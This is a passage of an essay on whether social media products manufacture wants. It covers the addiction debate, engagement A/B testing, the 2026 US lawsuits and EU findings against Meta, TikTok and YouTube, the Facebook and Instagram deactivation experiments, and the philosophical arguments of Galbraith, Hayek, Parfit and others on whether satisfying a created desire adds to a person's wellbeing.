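Berridge and Robinson often put "wanting" in quotation marks because they mean a pull that a cue can trigger and that may conflict with a person's considered goals. The action and pleasure theories of desire imply different answers about whether Ana wants videos that give her no pleasure, and the laboratory evidence doesn't settle which is right. A desire theorist still has to decide whether a craving of this kind is the sort of desire whose satisfaction counts as good for her.

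### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Psychiatrists accept that a behaviour can be addictive without a drug. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, classes gambling disorder with the drug addictions, and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 adds gaming disorder. Neither lists social media addiction. Supporters of the term point to heavy users who think about the apps constantly, feel distressed without them, try and fail to cut down, and let school or work suffer. Clinicians also use these signs to recognise gambling disorder.

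Critics reply that questionnaires built from such signs also catch ordinary enthusiasm. Liam Satchell and colleagues (2021) adapted social media addiction questions to ask about time with friends in person, and 69% of 807 respondents met the criteria for "offline-friend addiction". Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2025), in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, found that 18% of a sample of American Instagram users thought they were at least somewhat addicted, while only 2% had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction. In a further experiment, users led to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it. Anderson and Wood think most heavy use is habit.

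The distinction matters more for diagnosis and treatment than for the problem of manufactured wants. If Anderson and Wood are right and 2% of users are at risk, the other 98% may still include many people like Ana, whose wants a product has changed but who would never qualify for a diagnosis. An illness can also have causes other than the product.

### How a company can produce a craving that nobody planned

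A product team usually begins with a number it wants to raise, such as average minutes of use per day. It then runs an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns some users to a new version of the app, leaves the others on the old one, and compares the averages after a week or two. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the new version. The team keeps the change if the number has gone up and drops it if not, then tries another.

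If a company keeps forty changes that each add 1% to viewing time, and the effects compound, viewing time rises by about 49% (1.01^40 ≈ 1.49), so an hour a day becomes about an hour and a half. Perhaps some of those changes helped people find better videos and others made the app harder to put down. The team counts both kinds as successes because its test measures viewing time.

An average also doesn't show which users account for a gain. In a test group of 1,000 people who watch for an average of an hour a day, a change in the timing of notifications might have no effect on 950 of them and lead the other 50 to watch for 40 minutes longer each day. The group's average would rise by two minutes, or about 3%. If the team then adopted the change for everyone, it would have given one person in twenty a new compulsion, though its members might believe they had made the app slightly better for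 all their users.

Short-term increases in use can be misleading. *Five Puzzling Outcomes Explained* (Kohavi et al., 2012) describes a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave people in one test very poor results. Queries per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts. Microsoft recognised this as a failure and argued for measuring how often people came back instead. Meta's analysts reported in 2022 that sending people fewer Facebook notifications reduced their use at first, but that after a year use had recovered and satisfaction had risen. Meta would have rejected the change after a two-week test. Firms can therefore select for something better than short-term use, but return visits and long-term use are still measures of engagement, and a compulsion would raise both.

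Companies may also have encouraged heavy use deliberately. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports testimony from Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even to the detriment of their mental wellbeing. But a company can produce compulsive use without intending to. If it keeps whatever raises use, and a craving raises use, it will tend to produce cravings. The company profits from satisfying these cravings, so they are manufactured preferences even if every engineer involved would regret them.

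### What American courts have heard

Intention and knowledge matter much more in court. In the first case of its kind to reach a verdict, a 20-year-old Californian named Kaley said that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child and caused anxiety, body dysmorphia (distress about imagined or slight flaws in appearance) and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap, Snapchat's owner, settled with her before the trial. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew that the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused Kaley substantial harm (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*).

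The award was $6 million, half compensatory and half punitive, with Meta to pay 70%. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) describes internal Meta documents that her lawyers showed the jury. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, even though Instagram's minimum age is 13. These documents are evidence that Meta wanted young users to form a lasting attachment to the product, not just to try it.

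The defence questioned whether social media addiction is a scientifically valid idea. It also suggested that alleged abuse by Kaley's parents had caused her problems, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). After the verdict, Meta said teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google, which owns YouTube, said YouTube was a streaming platform rather than a social media site. In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused both companies a new trial. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her view that there was "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had harmed Kaley regardless of its content. Both companies said they would appeal.

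A second case ended sooner, when Meta settled with 47 states in August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland. The states claimed that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children and had hidden the harm. Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years but still denies wrongdoing. Part of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and making matching payments. The terms still required the court's approval when the California Attorney General announced them in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

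The autumn trial in Los Angeles would have been the first to put Snapchat's design before a jury. The plaintiffs, two girls aged 16 and 18, blamed autoplay, infinite scroll and other features for compulsive habits, depression and eating disorders. Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled with both girls, leaving Snap as the only defendant. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap then settled too, and the girls' lawyers announced the deal on 2 November. The trial produced no finding about Snapchat, and all the companies have denied designing their platforms to addict young people. The earlier Los Angeles verdict therefore remains the only jury finding on whether such a design injured a particular user. More than 3,300 similar cases were pending in California's state courts in June, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*.

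### What European regulators have found

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and to take reasonable measures against them, so the European Commission doesn't have to show that an app injured anyone in particular. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had done neither adequately. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. It describes users' brains as shifting into "autopilot mode", a loose phrase that fits the evidence on habit better than the evidence on craving. The Commission also objected that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how long minors spent on it at night.

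In July the European Commission made a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) suggests changes that go further in some respects than Meta's American settlement and would also apply to adults.

| Feature | Meta's settlement, for under-18s | Changes the Commission suggests to Meta |
|---|---|---|
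| Infinite scroll | A prompt after every 15 minutes of scrolling, and a default limit of two hours a day | Off by default, with effective breaks |
| Autoplay | Users can turn it off | Off by default |
| Notifications | Blocked by default at night and in school hours | None specified |
| Like counts | Hidden | None specified |
| Personalised ranking | Users can choose a feed without it | Make it less engagement-oriented |

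DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* reports the 15-minute prompts and the autoplay control. Most of the settlement's terms restrict particular features or hours and don't change how Meta makes money. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects to this because advertisers still pay for young people's attention. The group's worry seems reasonable if Meta keeps testing how changes affect viewing time, because the tests would find whatever else holds people's attention within the new limits.

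In November the Commission found, again provisionally, that TikTok's main feed could lead people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness or body image, and it suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to rank videos. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called this the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

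The companies reject all three findings. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, and said that the November ones distorted how its platform works. In *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (Duffy, 2026), Meta said that the Commission had overlooked its accounts for teenagers, which let parents block Instagram at night and cap use at 15 minutes a day. The Commission answers that users can easily dismiss the time reminders and that parents need time and skill to use the parental controls. It has not made a final decision in any of these cases. If it confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

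### Is liability for design liability for speech?

In the United States, the companies' main legal defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Kuhl held that it doesn't cover a company's own design choices. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), thinks design can't be separated from content in this way. He argues that nobody would get hooked on an Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay and recommendations if it showed only videos of paint drying, so the harm comes from the content. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who regards the way a service arranges other people's posts as an editorial decision. If so, holding Meta liable for the arrangement makes it liable for publishing. Every forum and search engine arranges material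 somehow, and many of them couldn't afford to defend a lawsuit over it.

The paint example shows that design needs content to hook anyone, but it doesn't show that design makes no difference. A slot machine that never paid out would hook nobody either, yet the schedule of payouts affects how long people play. In the Netflix experiment, changing autoplay but not the films changed people's viewing. Kuhl's distinction therefore has some support as a claim about causes.

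Goldman's legal point holds despite this reply, because a choice can affect people's behaviour and still be editorial. The point is strongest for ranking, since deciding which video Ana sees next resembles deciding what goes on a front page. It is much weaker for a notification at two in the morning or a counter that resets at midnight, which express little. An appeal court could treat the features differently, although the jury gave a single verdict on each company's design as a whole.

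### What a finding of harm leaves open

Kaley's jury had to decide whether negligent design was a substantial cause of her injuries. The jurors didn't need to choose between theories of wellbeing, because depression is bad for a person on all the main ones. They also didn't need to decide whether the hours she spent on the apps did her any good. She could have enjoyed many of those hours and still had a valid claim, just as someone can win damages for food poisoning from a meal they enjoyed.

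Suppose Ana sleeps enough and isn't depressed, but after a year of small changes to the app she feels a strong pull toward videos she finds only mildly pleasant. She has no injury to show a jury. The law on harm doesn't settle her case, because hedonists and desire theorists can disagree about whether she has lost anything.

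## Whether heavy users benefit

To find out whether Ana gains from her three hours on the app, researchers can ask how much money she would want for giving it up, pay her to leave and see how she feels, or offer her a way to limit her use and see whether she takes it. Each method assumes something different about wellbeing.

A person's willingness to accept is the lowest payment for which she would give something up, and economists commonly use it to measure what that thing is worth to her. To get honest answers about an app, researchers can ask for her price first and then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least her price, she takes the money and gives up the app. Otherwise, she keeps the app and gets no money. Suppose Ana would leave for $80 but asks for $120, hoping for more. If the offer is $100, she misses a deal she would have liked. This method relies on the standard premise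 that people are the best judges of their own wellbeing, and it suits a desire theorist.

For a hedonist, measuring mood is a good way to tell whether heavy users benefit, as long as their survey answers reflect how they feel. If we instead offer users limits on their phone use, we have to assume that what Ana wants in advance is a better guide to her good than what she wants with the phone in her hand.

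### Paying people to leave

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked American Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was $100 and the mean was $180. Multiplying the mean by the roughly 172 million American users implies that Facebook was worth about $31 billion to them every four weeks.

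The economists then randomly chose some of the 61% of people who had asked for less than $102 and paid them to leave Facebook. Those who left watched more television alone, saw more of their family and friends, and knew less about the news. Their self-reported wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also kept using Facebook less after the payments ended, and put a lower value on it.

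Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. They worked with researchers at Meta, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. Participants all used Facebook or Instagram for at least 15 minutes a day and had agreed to leave the platform for $25 a week. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest received $25 to stay away for only the first week. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks off the platform. Afterwards, participants reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

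| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 standard deviations | 0.041 standard deviations |
| Where this would move the median user | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |
| Reduction in time on the platform | 37 minutes a day | 20 minutes a day |
| Reduction in time on all apps | 9 minutes a day | None detectable |

These effects are small. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, they are equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook improvement is 22% as large as that from an average psychological intervention, such as a mindfulness course, and the Instagram improvement is 15% as large. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested.

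Still, the experiment is limited evidence about life without social media. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so it mostly compared Instagram with those apps. If Ana left her video app for a similar one, her mood might not change even if both were bad for her.

As in a company's A/B tests, a small average effect can also come from a large effect on a few people. If one user in ten improved by 0.6 standard deviations and the rest didn't change, the average improvement would still be 0.06. Allcott and colleagues found that women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations after leaving Instagram, and that leaving Facebook had a larger effect on people over 35. The researchers hadn't specified these comparisons in advance, so they are suggestive at best. For someone like Ana, the more relevant comparison is between heavy and light users. If each hour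 did further harm, heavy users should have gained more from leaving, but the researchers found no significant difference between people with above-median and below-median use.

Participants knew the experiment was about leaving social media, and some may have reported feeling better because they thought the researchers expected it. Asking both groups to leave for at least a week reduces this risk but can't remove it. If there was such a bias, the true benefit of leaving is even smaller than the measured one. The weighted average of seven earlier experiments was larger, at 0.11, but their estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, and the lowest and highest both came from studies of about 150 people. The evidence suggests that leaving has a small average benefit, at least for people willing to leave for a fairly small payment.

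### Why people want so much money to feel better

It seems odd that someone would ask for $100 to do something that improves her mood. Part of the explanation is that the high prices and the better moods came partly from different people. The 2018 experiment compared moods only among people who asked for $102 or less, but those who asked for more raised the average price to $180. They may be the people who benefit most from Facebook or those who would find it hardest to stop, and we can't tell which from their prices alone.

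The price may also reflect things that a mood survey does not measure. A man who runs a football club through Facebook could be calmer without it and still want $100 to make up for having to phone everyone. Someone who wants to follow politics may accept that the news upsets her. A desire theorist can count these as real benefits, in which case the price is accurate and the mood survey is too narrow.

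People might also be wrong about what leaving is like. In Bernheim's terms, someone who expects a miserable month and has a pleasant one has made an indirect error, and the price she asked for leaving was too high. Users valued Facebook less after four weeks away, which fits this explanation, and Allcott and colleagues suggest that standard measures may overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. But users' tastes may also have changed. After a month away, a person may have lost some of the habit that made the app valuable to her, so her old price could have been correct for her old tastes.

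People can even demand a high price to give up a product because the product has made it painful to stop. Parfit's addict would ask for a lot of money to go without tomorrow's injection, but that price reflects what the injection is worth to him now that he is addicted, so it doesn't show that he gained by becoming addicted.

### Use that people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimated how much less people would use their phones if they had no trouble controlling themselves. They model addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using a phone today makes people want to use it more later, and self-control problems, in which people use their phones more than they would have chosen in advance.

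A person's habit is a stock, *s*, built up from past use. If she uses the apps for an amount *x* in period *t*, the stock in the next period is

*s*ₜ₊₁ = ρ(*s*ₜ + *x*ₜ),

where ρ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and Ana, who has no habit yet, watches for 60 minutes. Her stock is 30 in the next period, and if she then watches nothing, it falls to 15 in the one after. Her benefit in each period, in dollars, is

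*u* = (η/2)*x*² + ζ*xs* + φ*s* + (ξ − *p*)*x*.

Here ξ is the basic appeal of the apps and *p* is their price. Because η is negative, each extra minute is worth less than the one before. The term ζ*xs* makes each minute worth more to someone with a stronger habit, while φ*s* is the habit's direct effect on her wellbeing, good or bad, however much she uses the apps now. At the moment of use, she chooses as if her benefit were *u* + γ*x*, where γ is temptation. By assumption, temptation increases the pull of each minute but not its benefit.

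To measure these forces, the economists recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020 and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They told a randomly chosen quarter of the participants that, starting in three weeks, they could earn a bonus for using the apps less. The bonus paid $50 for each hour cut from average daily use over three weeks, or $2.50 for each hour avoided. Average use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, use was still 19 minutes a day lower than without the bonus, and in the next three weeks it was 12 minutes lower. This lasting effect is what one would expect if use is habit-forming.

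Cutting down before the bonus began would have weakened the habit and made the money easier to earn. People hardly did so, although they correctly predicted that the bonus would affect their use after it ended. They seem to have understood that habits form, but not to have considered this when deciding how much to use the apps.

The other treatment let people set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and most people couldn't immediately override a limit once they reached it. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the last weeks of the experiment. Use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Someone who always used her phone as much as she had planned would have no reason to pay for the feature.

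The 22 minutes understate the effect of temptation, because using the apps less also weakens the habit, which reduces use further. Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems, use would eventually fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. As a simplified calculation, suppose each minute of lasting reduction weakens the habit enough to cut another 0.54 minutes. The total reduction *T* is then 22 + 0.54*T*, or about 48 minutes. If the 31% average applied to Ana, she would cut about 56 of her 180 minutes.

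Brookings' research summary, *Digital addiction*, reports that addiction drives about one-third of social media use. This wording is slightly loose, because the estimate includes web browsers and leaves out TikTok. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic. Its surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so a limit feature buried in a phone's settings would probably have less effect. However, most of the alternative assumptions the economists tried imply larger self-control problems.

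The estimate measures wasted time only if people are right when they plan and wrong when they give in, which isn't always so. Someone might plan on Sunday to skip dessert all week, eat cake at a friend's birthday on Friday and be glad she did. In the phone experiment, people in both treatment groups said they had less trouble putting the phone down and lost less sleep to it, which suggests their plans were right. The bonus group also scored higher on a wellbeing index, mainly because they concentrated better and were less easily distracted. But there was no statistically significant improvement in their happiness or life satisfaction. The case for discounting the 31% therefore rests more on people's wish for control than on evidence that they felt happier with it.

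The model also values the other 69% of use generously. In it, a habit makes an hour of use worth more, whatever caused the habit. Parfit's addict might plan every injection in advance and never take more than he intended. He would have no self-control problem, so the method would not count any of his use as unwanted. A large negative φ could represent the harm of his addiction in the model, but the 31% measures only use beyond what people plan, and a company can influence their plans too.

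### When everyone would rather leave together

Ana could also have a reason to keep an app she wishes didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call it a product market trap when many people feel pressure to use a product because others do, though they would prefer a world without it. Their paper, *Product market traps in social media*, tests for such traps among more than 1,000 American college students.

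According to the Hamilton Project (2026), an economic policy programme at Brookings, almost all the users in the sample would pay for access as long as others stayed on the platforms. They valued four weeks of TikTok at an average of $55. But when the economists asked how much they would need to be paid if everyone on their campus, themselves included, had to leave for four weeks, the users were instead willing to pay an average of $24 for this to happen.

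The two answers are consistent. Take a campus without TikTok as the starting point, and give it a value of zero:

| Situation for an average TikTok user | Value over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Nobody on campus has TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone has it, including her | −$24 |
| Everyone has it except her | −$79 |

The last figure is $55 below the one above it because her own access is worth $55 to her while the others have theirs. A standard welfare calculation includes only that difference. For 1,000 such users, it would show a benefit of $55,000, although together they are $24,000 worse off than if nobody on campus had the app. Students who don't use TikTok are left out and get nothing from using the app to offset that. The Hamilton Project reports that including this minority raised the average payment for a campus without TikTok to $43. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn,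 Handel and colleagues (2025) reach the same overall conclusion about both TikTok and Instagram, finding that welfare is positive on the standard measure but negative once they count the effects on people who stay off.

This calculation doesn't require anyone's tastes to change. A student could rank the three situations in the same order before TikTok existed and after everyone had joined. At first, she has the situation she likes best. Once her friends join, that situation is no longer available, and she takes the better of the two that remain. The app has removed an alternative, as the company did when it closed Ana's recipe website. The student's desire to join isn't a manufactured preference merely because she would rather not need to join. Bursztyn and colleagues found that fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a product they wanted everyone to lose.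 A company could encourage that fear, but the trap would exist even if it didn't.

The value of access to TikTok also fell, from $55 to $39, when students considered a campus with fewer other users. This is weaker evidence of a trap than users' willingness to pay for everyone to leave. A telephone is also worth less if fewer people have one, but few people would pay for everybody to lose their telephones. However, users had to imagine a campus without TikTok, which they may never have experienced, and some may have liked the idea of a month's break without wanting a permanent one. The average also conceals users who would be sorry to see the app go. But the economists attached real incentives to the choices, which makes the answers more credible than those in an ordinary opinion poll.

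The trap helps explain why people want so much money to leave a platform alone, since they lose contact with friends who stay. It also limits what the deactivation experiments can show about the effects of a law. Participants in those experiments left while everyone else stayed, and they still felt slightly better. If missing out dampened their mood, everyone leaving together might have improved it more.

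National age limits come closer to testing this, because they remove many young people from a platform at once. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. But because the law covers everyone under 16, researchers have no randomly chosen group of the same age for comparison. They could compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, but the older group also loses contact with younger friends, so the comparison might miss part of the effect. Some 15-year-olds will get around the ban. If they are the ones who most want to be online, comparing those who leave with those who stay would mix up the effect of leaving with other differences between the groups.

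### Comparing Ana with someone who never started

All the experiments on leaving begin with people who already use the product. They can show whether Ana is better off in the weeks after she stops, but not whether she would have been better off if she had never wanted the videos. Six weeks away may not bring back the evenings she used to have, especially if her friends have grown used to seeing her less.

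Facebook reached different American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) could compare students who had it with students who didn't yet. They found that access worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed then, so the result may not apply to a modern video app, but the same approach could work for other products that arrive in some places before others.

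Suppose researchers ran the ideal experiment, randomly giving the app to half of a large group of people who had never used anything like it. A year later, the two halves are equally healthy, see their friends equally often and enjoy their evenings equally. The only difference is that the app users have acquired a strong desire for the videos, which they satisfy every night and don't regret. A hedonist would say that neither half is better off. On the simplest desire theory, the app users are better off, because they have an additional strong desire that they satisfy. More participants or a better mood survey wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both sides already accept the results.

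## The argument that satisfying a manufactured want adds nothing

A desire theorist who thinks the app users in that experiment have gained nothing needs a reason to leave their new desire out of the sum. One possible reason is that the company satisfying the desire also created it. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) used this idea to attack the belief that rich countries need ever more consumer goods. He wanted them to spend more on public services instead.

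### Galbraith's demons

Galbraith imagines a man who wakes each morning to find that demons have filled him with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, or orange squash. We would have good reason to help him get these goods, however odd his wants. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and every attempt to satisfy them stirred them to greater effort, he might ask whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith thought rich societies were in this second position, because they produce wants along with the goods. He called this the dependence effect.

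His argument has two conclusions, at lines 4 and 6:

1. The case for producing more consumer goods rests on the urgency of the wants they satisfy.
2. Wants cannot support that case if production itself creates them.
3. In a rich society, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies.
4. So the urgency of those wants does not show that more production is urgent.
5. When production creates a want and then satisfies it, the person ends up no better off than if neither had happened.
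6. So satisfying such wants adds nothing to a person's good.

Galbraith didn't always go as far as line 6. In his formal summary, he concludes only that we can't assume welfare is greater when production is higher, and adds that it "may be the same". Elsewhere in the book, he puts the "utility or urgency" of contrived demand at zero.

Another of his examples shows how much the two conclusions differ. A well-meaning citizen raises money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. More beds are a poor answer to that problem, as line 4 would suggest. But a pedestrian with a broken leg gains a great deal from a bed, so line 6 is false of her. She is better off in hospital than in the road, though worse off than if the doctor had not hit her.

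Premise 5 also depends on a theory of wellbeing. Suppose a town's wants have a total strength of 100, and its economy satisfies 80 of that. Production then grows enough to satisfy 100, but the growth creates new wants that bring the total to 120. If wellbeing depends on how much people want but don't have, nothing has improved, because the gap is still 20, whereas on the simplest desire theory the town has gained 20.

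Galbraith also argued that a want can't be very urgent if a firm can talk people into it, since nobody needs to tell a hungry man that he wants food. This is a rule of thumb at best. Someone with high blood pressure may feel well and want no tablets until a doctor persuades her, yet the tablets could save her life.

### Hayek and the taste for novels

The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 with *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (reprinted by the Mises Institute, 2025). He agreed that people wouldn't want most things if nobody produced them. He thought our only innate wants are probably for food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. But he argued that if contrived wants were worthless, literature would be worthless too, since nobody wanted novels before anyone had written one. His own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope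 did not originate with him, and schools try to give children a taste for literature, even employing writers to do it.

Galbraith had invited this reply by writing that urgent wants must be "original with" the person who has them. Hayek's examples defeat that claim, but Galbraith's argument didn't depend on it. In his first demon story, the man's wants come from outside him, and Galbraith thought they still justified finding goods to satisfy them. He objected only when the process that satisfies a want also creates it.

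Hayek saw that literature also fits that description. How much this weakens the argument depends on why novels are good. A hedonist can point to the pleasure of reading Austen, and an objective list theorist to what her readers learn about people. Neither defends novels by citing the desire for them, so both can accept premise 2. A desire theorist can't give this kind of answer, because if novels are good for readers only because readers want them, a rule that discounts every want a supplier created will discount the want for novels. Hayek has therefore refuted line 6 as a general claim, but he has not shown that a want justifies the production that created it.

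Hayek also replied that producers don't determine what people want. Each firm tries to, but so do its competitors, the example of other consumers has a much stronger influence, and people can still choose among everything on offer. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine consumers' wants.

This reply works quite well for soup and detergent, where an extra week of adverts usually achieves little. It is weaker for an app whose makers can test every change on randomly chosen users and keep whatever increases viewing. They still don't determine Ana's wants, but they can influence them a great deal. Firms acting separately can also have a large combined effect. In Dubois and colleagues' model of the crisp market, total sales fell far more when every firm stopped advertising than when one leading brand did. Ana can choose among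 video apps, but if their makers all keep whatever increases viewing, switching won't protect her from the craving.

Hayek also denied that foolish spending shows people have no important needs left. He recalled Europeans who went short of food to dress respectably. They may have been misguided, but they still needed the food. This objection counts more against Galbraith's policy than against his argument about wants, since a family that wastes money on contrived wants may still have private needs that matter more than public services.

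### When the seller profits from the want

A narrower version of the argument covers only manufactured preferences, which someone produces because satisfying them is profitable. A teacher usually earns the same salary whether or not her pupils go on reading, but the company behind Ana's app can choose which want to create based on what it will earn. Suppose it could give her a taste for live cooking lessons, on which it would make £1 a month after paying the cooks, or an equally strong taste for short clips, on which it would make £5. It has a reason to produce the taste for clips even if the lessons would do her more good.

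The strength of Ana's want is then poor evidence that the clips benefit her, because the company would have been just as keen to create the want if the clips did nothing for her. Similarly, we learn little about a restaurant's food from a review the restaurant paid for, though the food may be excellent. But we can't infer from the company's motive that its users gain nothing. Publishers also profit from the taste for Austen, and that doesn't make her novels any worse.

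### Parfit's drug

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) describes a case of an addictive drug that involves almost nothing but a want and its satisfaction. Each morning you want an injection. This desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, and it would start to hurt only if it went unsatisfied for an hour, which never happens. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

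You would probably prefer not to become an addict, and would regret it afterwards. But these preferences might be fairly weak, since you would dislike only the idea of being addicted and the nuisance of carrying supplies. If their total strength is 50 and the strength of each morning's desire is 10, the satisfied desires outweigh them by the sixth morning. Theories that add up satisfied desires and subtract frustrated ones, which Parfit calls "Summative", therefore count the addiction as a benefit.

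An obvious repair is to ignore any desire that the person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because it would imply that agony isn't bad for the person suffering it. She intensely wants not to be in agony, but she would prefer not to have this desire, since on his view a sensation that she didn't mind wouldn't be painful. The repaired theory would therefore ignore her desire.

Parfit prefers to ask how you want your life as a whole, or some large part of it, to go. He calls a preference of this kind global. When you prefer a life without the drug, you have already taken the morning cravings into account, so a global theory doesn't count them again. Parfit makes the same point with a choice between fifty superb years and an extremely long life that is barely worth living. If a superb year scores 100 and a barely worthwhile one scores 1, a summing theory ranks the long life higher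 once it passes 5,000 years, but Parfit would still prefer the fifty superb years.

Global theories give a clear answer about Ana if, like Parfit's addict, she would prefer a life without the three hours both before and after acquiring the habit. They help less if the company has changed her view of her life as a whole, so that she would once have chosen her old evenings but is now content with the new ones. Parfit describes a similar case in which he could go to a party or stay at home with *King Lear*, and would be glad of whichever he chose. He suggests that the better evening is the one he would be gladder to have chosen. Under that rule, the company could make its app good for Ana by making her glad enough to have it.

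### Adding up Ana's wants

Suppose that before installing the app, Ana satisfied wants with a total strength of 6, such as wanting to cook and see her friends. The app adds a craving of strength 5, which it always satisfies, and displaces earlier wants with a total strength of 2.

| Wants that count | Before the app | With the app | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 | +3 |
| All except the craving | 6 | 4 | −2 |

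These figures assume that Ana no longer has the displaced wants. If she still has them and we subtract them as frustrated, her total with the app is 4 + 5 − 2 = 7, a gain of 1. If we also leave out the satisfied craving, her total is 4 − 2 = 2, a loss of 4. Either way, whether she has gained or lost depends on whether we count the 5.

### Satisfying old desires and creating new ones

In 1989 the political philosopher Brian Barry suggested a way to leave out the 5 without finding fault with the craving. He was answering John Rawls's objection that people who value desire satisfaction must be ready to abandon their loyalties whenever new aims promise more of it. Barry thought Rawls had misread them, because they could hold that it is good to satisfy the desires people actually have without seeing any benefit in giving people more desires to satisfy. He compared this with the view in population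 ethics that we should make people happy but needn't create happy people.

Ana gains 3 by installing the app if acquiring a new desire and having it satisfied is itself a benefit, but she loses 2 if only her existing desires matter.

There is a good case for counting new desires. If a friend introduces you to climbing and you come to love it, she seems to have done you a favour, though you had no earlier desire to climb. Counting new desires also helps explain why death is bad for a newborn baby, who has no desires about the next eighty years but would have gone on to form and satisfy many. But it also implies that Parfit's injections benefit the addict. Christoph Fehige gives a simpler example, without withdrawal pains. We paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. It is hard to see how this benefits her.

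Someone who counts only existing desires avoids these results but has to explain what happens once a new desire exists. Now that Ana craves the videos, they seem to do her some good, if only by ending the craving. Fehige accounts for this by treating a desire like a debt, which satisfaction merely clears. The craving and its satisfaction then add −5 + 5 = 0, which fits Galbraith's remark that production "only fills a void that it has itself created". But on this view, a woman who gets everything she ever wants is no better off than if she had never existed, and worse off if even one wish goes unmet. One could instead count only the desires a person has when she decides, but then a twenty-year-old who doesn't care about old age gains nothing by saving for it.

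In a related proposal, the philosopher Dale Dorsey holds that self-interest never gives a person a reason to change what she wants. Yu (2022) objects in *Hidden Desires* with the case of a man who desperately wants to be taller. He can't grow, but he would be much better off if he came to want the height he has. That would be an adaptive preference, and he has good reason to acquire it.

### The desire machine

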